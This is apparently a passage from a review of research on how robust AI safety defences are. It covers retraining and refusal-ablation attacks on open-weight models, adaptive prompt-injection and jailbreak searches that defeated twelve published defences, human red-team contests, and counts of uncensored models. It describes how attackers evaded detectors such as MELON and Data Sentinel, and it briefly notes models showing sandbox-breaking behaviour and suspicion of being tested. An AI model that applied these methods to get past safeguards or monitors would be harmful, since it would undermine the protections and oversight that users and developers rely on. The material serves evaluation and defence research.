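| One alternative training objective | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, main attack | 76.8% | 46.0% |
| Main test under four other judges | 13.5–21.6% | 10.2–16.9% |

In the main test, the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as those in the simulated attacks. With examples from elsewhere, Patcher's lead fell from 30 percentage points to 21 and then to 9. The most damaging change to the training settings more than tripled the attack success rate against Patcher, although ordinary finetuning did even worse. One alternative training objective eliminated the lead. Patcher's designers suggest training against more varied attackers, which would probably help but take more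 compute.

The choice of judge matters just as much. Qwen3-Max was the judge for all the rates except those in the last row. Four other models judged the same experiment and put Patcher ahead by only 3 to 6 points. A student who labelled a sample of responses agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's verdicts that a response was harmful, depending on the collection, but the researchers report no such check for the other judges. Patcher was ahead under every judge, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

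Patcher added a moderate amount of training time, taking 2.25 hours compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety finetuning and 2.5 hours for TAR. Running the attack and the defence in parallel cut this to 1.55 hours but used about 91 gigabytes of memory, compared with 35 for ordinary finetuning. Simulating attacks more often made the model more resistant. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% with a new attack every 200 steps, compared with 18.2% with one every 1,000 steps. Simulations longer than 300 steps brought diminishing returns.

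TAR, the best of the five defences in May, did worst in June. On AdvBench, the retraining attack succeeded 91.2% of the time against TAR, compared with 56.0% against ordinary finetuning. The June researchers had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods, which may explain much of the difference. For Llama-3-8B, however, they used TAR's official release, and the attack's average success rate was still 73.9%, only slightly lower than the 76.8% against ordinary finetuning.

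### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, intervened much earlier, by filtering the text from which a model first learns. They removed documents related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the two-stage version, a keyword list flags suspicious documents, and a small classifier then selects which of them to remove. A stricter version removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

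The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio but found that the test rewarded guessing, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

The attacker then retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the filtered subject, which took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The filtered models resisted the retraining substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Their comparison models used circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training, to suppress the same knowledge after ordinary training. Those defences soon failed even when the retraining text was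 unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

An attacker can get around filtering by supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the passage, but an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage defeated every defence in the study. However, someone who already has the right passage can read it without a model, so the attack's success rate may overstate the added danger.

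Filtering also does not seem to produce a model that refuses. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as willingness to comply, which a model can learn from almost any text. Their own models were weak by current standards and had no chat training. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from related biology.

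### What the extra training buys

The attacks differed so much that their results do not give a ranking.

| Defence | Cost to the defender | Retraining attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | about 2 minutes per run | outside its threat model | not known |
| TAR, knowledge version | 10.7 points on MMLU | 1,000 steps, best of five runs | over 60% of biology questions right, up from about 25% |
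| TAR, refusal version | 20.6 points on MMLU | 1,000 examples, a tenth harmful | ASR 50.4%, compared with 76.6% undefended |
| Patcher | 1.55 to 2.25 times the training time | 2,000 steps, 200 harmful examples | ASR 20.9%, or 64.4% with other settings |
| Filtered training data | under 1% of training compute | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | resisted, unless the attacker also supplied the facts |

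A fairer test would give every defence the same attacks and measure safety and capability at intervals throughout the retraining. Multiplying the two scores at each point and taking the area under the resulting curve,

$$\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\cdot\text{capability}(t)\,dt,$$

gives little credit to a model that stays safe only because it has stopped working. TAR would lose much of its advantage on such a measure.

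Compute-intensive training can make refusal somewhat resistant to retraining with around 1,000 examples or 2,000 steps. This resistance is too weak to stop a determined attacker, who can change the settings, repeat the run or switch to ablation. Nobody has shown that a post-hoc edit can provide even this much resistance. DDO probably wouldn't slow retraining much, because it leaves nearly all of the model's weights and knowledge in place, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

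The case for acting before release is stronger for filtering training data than for editing a finished model, because an edit can make knowledge harder to reach but leaves it in the model for retraining to recover. Filtering adds relatively little computation only if the developer is about to train a model anyway. It took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 H100 graphics processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, and a developer with a finished model would also have to repeat its entire training.

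O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large budget, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and a few thousand more require few extra resources. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble. It is still unknown how much of that material an attacker would need.

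## Adaptive prompt attacks and human red teams

An attacker needs a model's weights to ablate its refusals or retrain it. Someone using a hosted model can change only the text it receives. They can jailbreak the model by rewording a harmful request until it answers, or attempt a prompt injection. As with the phased attack on DDO, these attacks become much stronger when the attacker looks at the result and tries again. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences this way and got past all of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

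### How the attacks work

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each by its effect on the defended model, selects the most promising, and updates the way of proposing new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop:

- The gradient attack uses the model's parameters to estimate which pieces of text to replace. They consider it unreliable, because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and used it against only one defence.
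- The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write the attacks. The attacking model makes five attempts in a session and sees the response and the score after each. It runs 32 sessions for each request.
- The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and asks a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new versions of some of them, eight at a time. It may query the defended system up to 800 times.
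- The human attack was an online contest in which people wrote texts, watched what the model did and revised them.

The automated versions need a score that shows partial progress. The reinforcement learning method compares the sessions in a group with each other. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a study that trains attackers by the same method, give the weight of session $g$ in the next update as

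$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_g$ is the session's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If one session in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and the others get −0.6. If all four fail and earn 0, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Nasr and colleagues therefore scored attempts by how probable the defended model found the desired output, or had a second model rate them from 1 to 10. (They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker can find ways to raise its score without really succeeding.)

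### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Three are protective prompts: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which uses optimisation to find a prompt that blocks known attacks. Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Four are detectors that screen text for attacks. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know.

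On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. StruQ, which is supposed to stop planted text from making a model print a chosen phrase, failed in every case tested.

On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios to compare a fixed attack from the benchmark with their own search. The table shows the results for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 Mini for comparison. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

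| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
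| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | secret | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Several of these defences barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. Spotlighting's 1% rate, which makes its later failure look dramatic, was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate from 30% to 28%.

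The results for GPT-5 Mini show the danger of a fixed test even more clearly. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. Testing with only the fixed attack would therefore have made even a useless defence look perfect.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts add no robustness, and their Gemini results support this. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 scenarios out of 80. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they report that the search's results vary considerably between runs. The drop may therefore be partly luck, but researchers should repeat the test before dismissing it.

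The attacks also took less effort than one might expect, given the assumption that the attacker has abundant computing power. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 46 depending on the defence, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

### How much it helps to know the defence

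The tests of MELON partly separate what an attacker gains from knowing the defence from what it gains from feedback on each attempt. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags it, because the action probably came from the material rather than the user.

With Llama-3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. By chance, it found texts that caused the harmful action only in the normal run. Given details of the defence, it generated texts designed to work differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. The rate against the undefended model was 100%, so MELON reduced the attacker's success by 24 points when its workings were secret and by only 5 points when they were disclosed.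 These results are for one model, and variation between runs makes the exact gain from disclosure uncertain.

Most of the attack's success therefore came from feedback alone. Keeping the design secret helps a defender somewhat, but an attacker who can make a few hundred attempts may not need to know the design.

Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test question and checks whether the model can still repeat the key after reading the incoming text. If the model can't, Data Sentinel treats the text as an attack. The attacking model was given the methodology section of the Data Sentinel paper. Its first attempts failed, but during training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. Its attacks eventually passed the check while making the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

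### Cheap and trained defences compared

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test where they could. The search on AgentDojo comes closest to a fair comparison. MetaSecAlign is a finetuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the table compares it with the same base model using less resource-intensive defences. The median includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

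| Defence on Llama-3.3 70B | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (trained) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 54% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 29% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 51% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |

Training looks far better than a protective prompt under the fixed attack, and almost the same under the search. It did have two advantages. The attacker typically needed more than twice as many queries, and the finetuned model completed more ordinary tasks than the original. (MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks, slightly lower than the 5% here.)

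PIGuard, a small classifier, resisted the search best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 31%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay robust if adjusted to flag fewer harmless texts. Combining it with the trained model did not lower the attack success rate, which was 64%, but it raised the attacker's median number of queries from 45 to 93.

Nasr and colleagues think the trained defences failed because their designers had prepared the training attacks in advance or used weak ones. With image classifiers, training helped when the program generated strong new attacks throughout, but only against the kinds of attack it generated. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT generate attacks during training, but they were not among the twelve defences.

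### What human attackers found

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), did test latent adversarial training against people. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Up to three of them worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Reviewers and a classifier then had to confirm each success. The table compares the red teamers with six automated attacks on defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The DeRTa defence trains the model's outputs and does not target its internal activations.

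| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The comparison does not measure human skill alone, because the rules also differed. People could build up to a request over several turns, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one message and ran at default settings. Li and colleagues urge caution for this reason. The results still show that a low success rate under a set of standard attacks is a poor predictor of what a skilled person can do in half an hour. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

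Automated tests also ranked the defences differently than human red teams did. Automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0% against Cygnet, a closed model from some of the developers of Circuit Breakers, but people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, more than against Circuit Breakers.

Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that tries to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a finished model. Human red teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and spent 240 hours in total on the experiment. This fits the retraining results, in which methods that suppressed knowledge after training left much of it recoverable.

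A year later, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants defeated every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

People and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and each scenario was broken by at least one person. However, hundreds of people may have tried, while the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was roughly as good as a strong individual, and the crowd's advantage came at least partly from its many independent attempts.

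Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Adding MELON to Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4% among people who had not been told about the defense. But with PromptGuard, the rate rose for five of the six models in its challenge, including from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help an attacker, so differences in who took part and how hard they tried are a more plausible explanation.

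### Contests and AI attackers in 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a larger contest with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, with 8,648 successes. In most scenarios, participants had to make the model both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded. The most resistant model still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

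The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A shorter contest would therefore have found fewer weaknesses in each model, but with a similar success rate per attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The selected attacks that had broken the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had broken one open-weight model worked on the most resistant model. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a stronger model look almost invulnerable.

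Fixed collections also go out of date, so NIST, the US standards agency, recommends contests in which people attack real models and defences. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model developed by Reflection. A three-week public bug bounty followed, with large prizes for attacks on AI agents as companies deploy them.

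Other researchers have replaced the human attacker with a language model. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark with 21 scenarios, let an attacking model see each response and change its approach over 15 rounds. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. The attack succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Some of this increase may come from having more chances. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, 15 of them would succeed at least once

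$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

of the time. Luck could therefore explain much of the increase for a model that starts at 1%, but none of it for a model with a true starting rate of zero. Using three different attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone, so a test with a single AI attacker can miss more than half of what a group would find.

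OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of feedback by comparing two attackers given the same number of attempts. One made its attempts independently, while the other made them in sequence and could revise after each. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage was greatest with many attempts.

They then trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, against a changing group of defending models. They rewarded the attacker for valid attacks and each defender for resisting them and finishing its original task. They used many defenders because, against only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an attacker and a defender together. They tried two techniques meant to preserve variety, but these did not solve it, and they warn that the resulting defender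 may be weak against unfamiliar attacks.

On an internal copy of Gray Swan's 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%, according to OpenAI. In the 2025 comparison, by contrast, people beat the automated search. The new result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because fewer people had attacked GPT-5.1, which joined the contest late. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may also find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

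Dziemian and colleagues called their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This access was generous, but GPT-Red's result shows that a better attacker can find much more vulnerability.

### Defences that have done better

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results support this most clearly for PIGuard, which cut the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to 0%. Protect AI halved the rate, while PromptGuard and Model Armor made little difference. But PIGuard and Protect AI each also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

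The twelve defences also leave out plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL, a promising approach. In these systems, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such systems suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read a document before it knows what to do next. For tasks that can be planned in advance, however, these systems offer a stronger kind of protection than any of the twelve defences, because they do not depend on recognising an attack.

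GPT-5.6 is the most notable case of a trained defence resisting an adaptive attack. OpenAI trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, then had GPT-Red attack it with repeated queries in the copied contest. The success rate was below 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 3.77% for the version called Sol, and about 0.05% for attacks placed directly in the chat. All the human attacks from the 2025 contest failed. GPT-5.6 did less well against the strongest attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the test.

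OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and the test, so these results need independent confirmation. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and could adapt to GPT-5.6 only by querying it during the test. Training the attacker further against the finished GPT-5.6 would make the test harder. The evidence is also mostly about prompt injection, since GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images.

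The protection was also expensive, because training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. A large developer can spread that cost over many users and future models, but a smaller group that publishes an open-weight model probably cannot afford it.

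## Tests of deployed models and counts of modified ones

Outside researchers can check a developer's claims by attacking its deployed models, but usually only through the interface paying customers use. For open-weight models, they can also count the altered copies that people post online, which gives some idea of what attackers do outside the laboratory.

### An outside test of three Claude models

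Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated jailbreaks against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an unrestricted open-weight model wrote the attacks. When a response looked harmful, five judge models from five companies reviewed it, and it counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

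The attacks differ in how much they use the target's responses. Tree search tries several rewordings, keeps the most promising and repeats this for up to three rounds. A refinement loop rewrites one prompt after each refusal. Persuasion rewords the request once, without feedback, and the static attacks disguise it in fixed ways.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
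| Refinement loop | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

(The refinement loop covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.)

Static attacks alone would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost unbreakable. The static rate counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, which makes the gap between static attacks and tree search look slightly larger than it is. Together, the disguises broke at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8, assuming every success fell on a different request. Tree search's success rate was still at least eight times as high.

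Franco compares the three models by pooling the results of two attacks, tree search and persuasion. The average success rates are 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. But an attacker who tried both attacks on every request would have succeeded on between 8.8% and 16.4% of requests to Fable 5.1, depending on how often both worked on the same request.

The newest model therefore did worst, mainly because persuasion worked so much better on it than on Fable 5. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain part of the rise. Franco reasonably argues against this explanation that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar amount, whereas tree search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco also claims that leaving out empty responses removes the gap between the two Fable models under tree search, but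 the study's figures are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle how much the switch contributed to the rise, but Franco has not done this.

Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the pooled attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 only 56%; the rest got empty responses. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), so most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from not answering. An empty response is still a good result for a defender, provided that harmless requests get through. The study didn't test this because it used only harmful requests.

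Some of the missing responses may be due to the classifiers Anthropic places around the Fable models, which block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. The pooled success rate on cybersecurity was 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. Franco did not simulate the full set of protections in a finished product, such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, and expects that they would lower the rates further.

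Within each model's average, success rates also varied widely by subject. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of pooled attempts succeeded, while both Fable models stayed at or near zero. Against Fable 5.1, 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company choosing between these models would learn more from the results for the subjects it cares about than from the overall ranking.

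That ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree. If one judge's vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% compared with 9.9%. If all five had to agree, the rates would be 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic has reported prompt injection success rates by number of attempts for several models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* listed rates of 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after 100 for Claude Opus 4.5, and found no published figures for 100 attempts on OpenAI's o1, o3 or GPT-5.

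The card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also separates the results by setting and by whether safeguards were on, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. Anthropic could truthfully have published any one of these figures alone, and readers' impressions of the model would have varied greatly depending on which one it chose.

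The Opus 5 card compares the model with its rivals on a test from Gray Swan, the company behind the contests described earlier. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for an attacker with 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
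| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

After one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests and the number of attempts differ, so these results don't show that Opus 5 is nearly 30 times safer than Opus 4.6.

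The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's table is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. OpenAI reported a success rate below 4% for its trained attacker, GPT-Red, even with repeated queries. Both figures may be correct, since the attacks and scenarios differ, but each company published the figure that favored it. In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.6 Sol does barely better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained the newer model on GPT-Red's attacks. That training may have helped mostly against similar attacks. However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so an independent group should run both tests on both models before anyone relies on either figure.

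Anthropic released two more system cards in September 2026, *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Both state that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is the kind of worst-case claim a reader would want, but its strength depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

Both cards also describe a wider safety margin, in which the classifiers block some harmless requests as a precaution. The Opus 5.5 card adds results for the model working as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In those tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

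In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if attacks don't succeed more often, so block rates should be reported with attack success rates. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in both new models' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

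### How much effort an attack takes

A success rate does not measure the attacker's effort. The times and query counts from the earlier prompt attacks are rough measures of it. Another is the number of rounds Franco's tree search needed, and about half of its successes came in the first round. Franco concludes that searching longer gains the attacker little, but this search never ran past three rounds, while the search by Nasr and colleagues kept improving for 100 to 200 queries.

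Removing safety training from an open-weight model mainly takes money and computing time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites two earlier experiments. In one, a team removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. In the other, 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused.

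*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards against misuse. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, so that test results can inform decisions. A measure of the effort an attack takes would be especially useful in a safety case. If an expert needs three days of suspicious queries to find a working attack and the developer can spot and close the account within one day, the safeguard may be good enough even though the attack would eventually succeed. A success rate alone doesn't allow that comparison. The comparison also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't cut off an attacker by closing an account.

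### Who can test what

Developers have the best access to their models. They can switch each safeguard on and off, inspect the model's internals and attack a version that nobody else has seen. But they also sell these models and decide which results to publish.

A government institute has less reason to make a model look good and can use secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's former name, argues that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute was one of the outside groups that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security.

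The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but it also prevents everyone else from checking whether the attacks were strong, which is the main thing a reader needs to know about a low success rate.

Independent researchers like Franco can publish results that a developer would rather not see, but they have the least access and the smallest budgets. Franco ran out of credit during the first attempt at the refinement loop against Fable 5.1 and abandoned it because of the cost. A customer also cannot turn off a filter to find out whether the filter or the model stopped an attack.

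Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that would require independent testing and place evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These evaluators could repeat a company's tests with stronger attacks and more attempts. They would be most useful if they could also publish the results without the company's approval.

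### Counting altered copies of open-weight models

People who remove the safeguards from open-weight models often post the altered models online. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for labels such as "uncensored". By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, or project pages, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The site then hosted more than 2 million models, and one unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Models posted by five accounts made up 60.6% of the downloads of altered models.

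Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, counting partial answers as compliance. The sample was not random, since it favoured large and recent models from each family, but the results do show that the labels are often accurate. The test measured whether the models would answer, not whether their answers would help anyone commit a crime.

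A later count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), found 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 (28%) were original altered models. Compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers, made up 8,164, and the rest were merged models and datasets. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Deleting an original model therefore has little effect once others have copied it.

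These counts can be too high or too low. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as irrelevant, using an AI classifier whose accuracy nobody checked by hand. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so some of those 8,608 repositories may contain models that still have their safeguards. A keyword search also misses modified models whose names don't suggest the change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, say the biggest barrier to studying these models is finding them at scale. They looked for more using the relationships between models, and identified about 11,000.

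Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it daily. But one person can also download a model once and pass it to many others. Download figures were also missing for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories.

Even the breakdown by type is uncertain. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels instead of checking the files. The account with the most downloads had 21.5% of the total, and 10a Labs identifies it as a publisher of compressed copies.

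### What the counts show about attackers

The counts support part of Muhamed and colleagues' case for defences that need few resources, which assumes that most people rely on public tools or on copies that somebody else has altered. In late 2025, a new tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. According to 10a Labs, people posted about 89 original altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts posting them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. By early 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals.

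WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by refusal ablation, the method DDO is meant to resist, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also reported that these models outnumbered those altered in other ways.

Many people therefore respond when an attack becomes easier, which suggests that making it harder would deter some of them. The effect might be brief. In the same figures, a convenient tool written by one programmer accounted for more than half of the month's new altered models within weeks. A tool that included repeated phases of ablation could spread just as fast.

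Inferring harm from these counts is much harder. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and its classifier labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each, so most probably attracted little attention. A posted program is evidence of its author's intent, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to hurt someone, or that the altered model gave them help they couldn't have found elsewhere.

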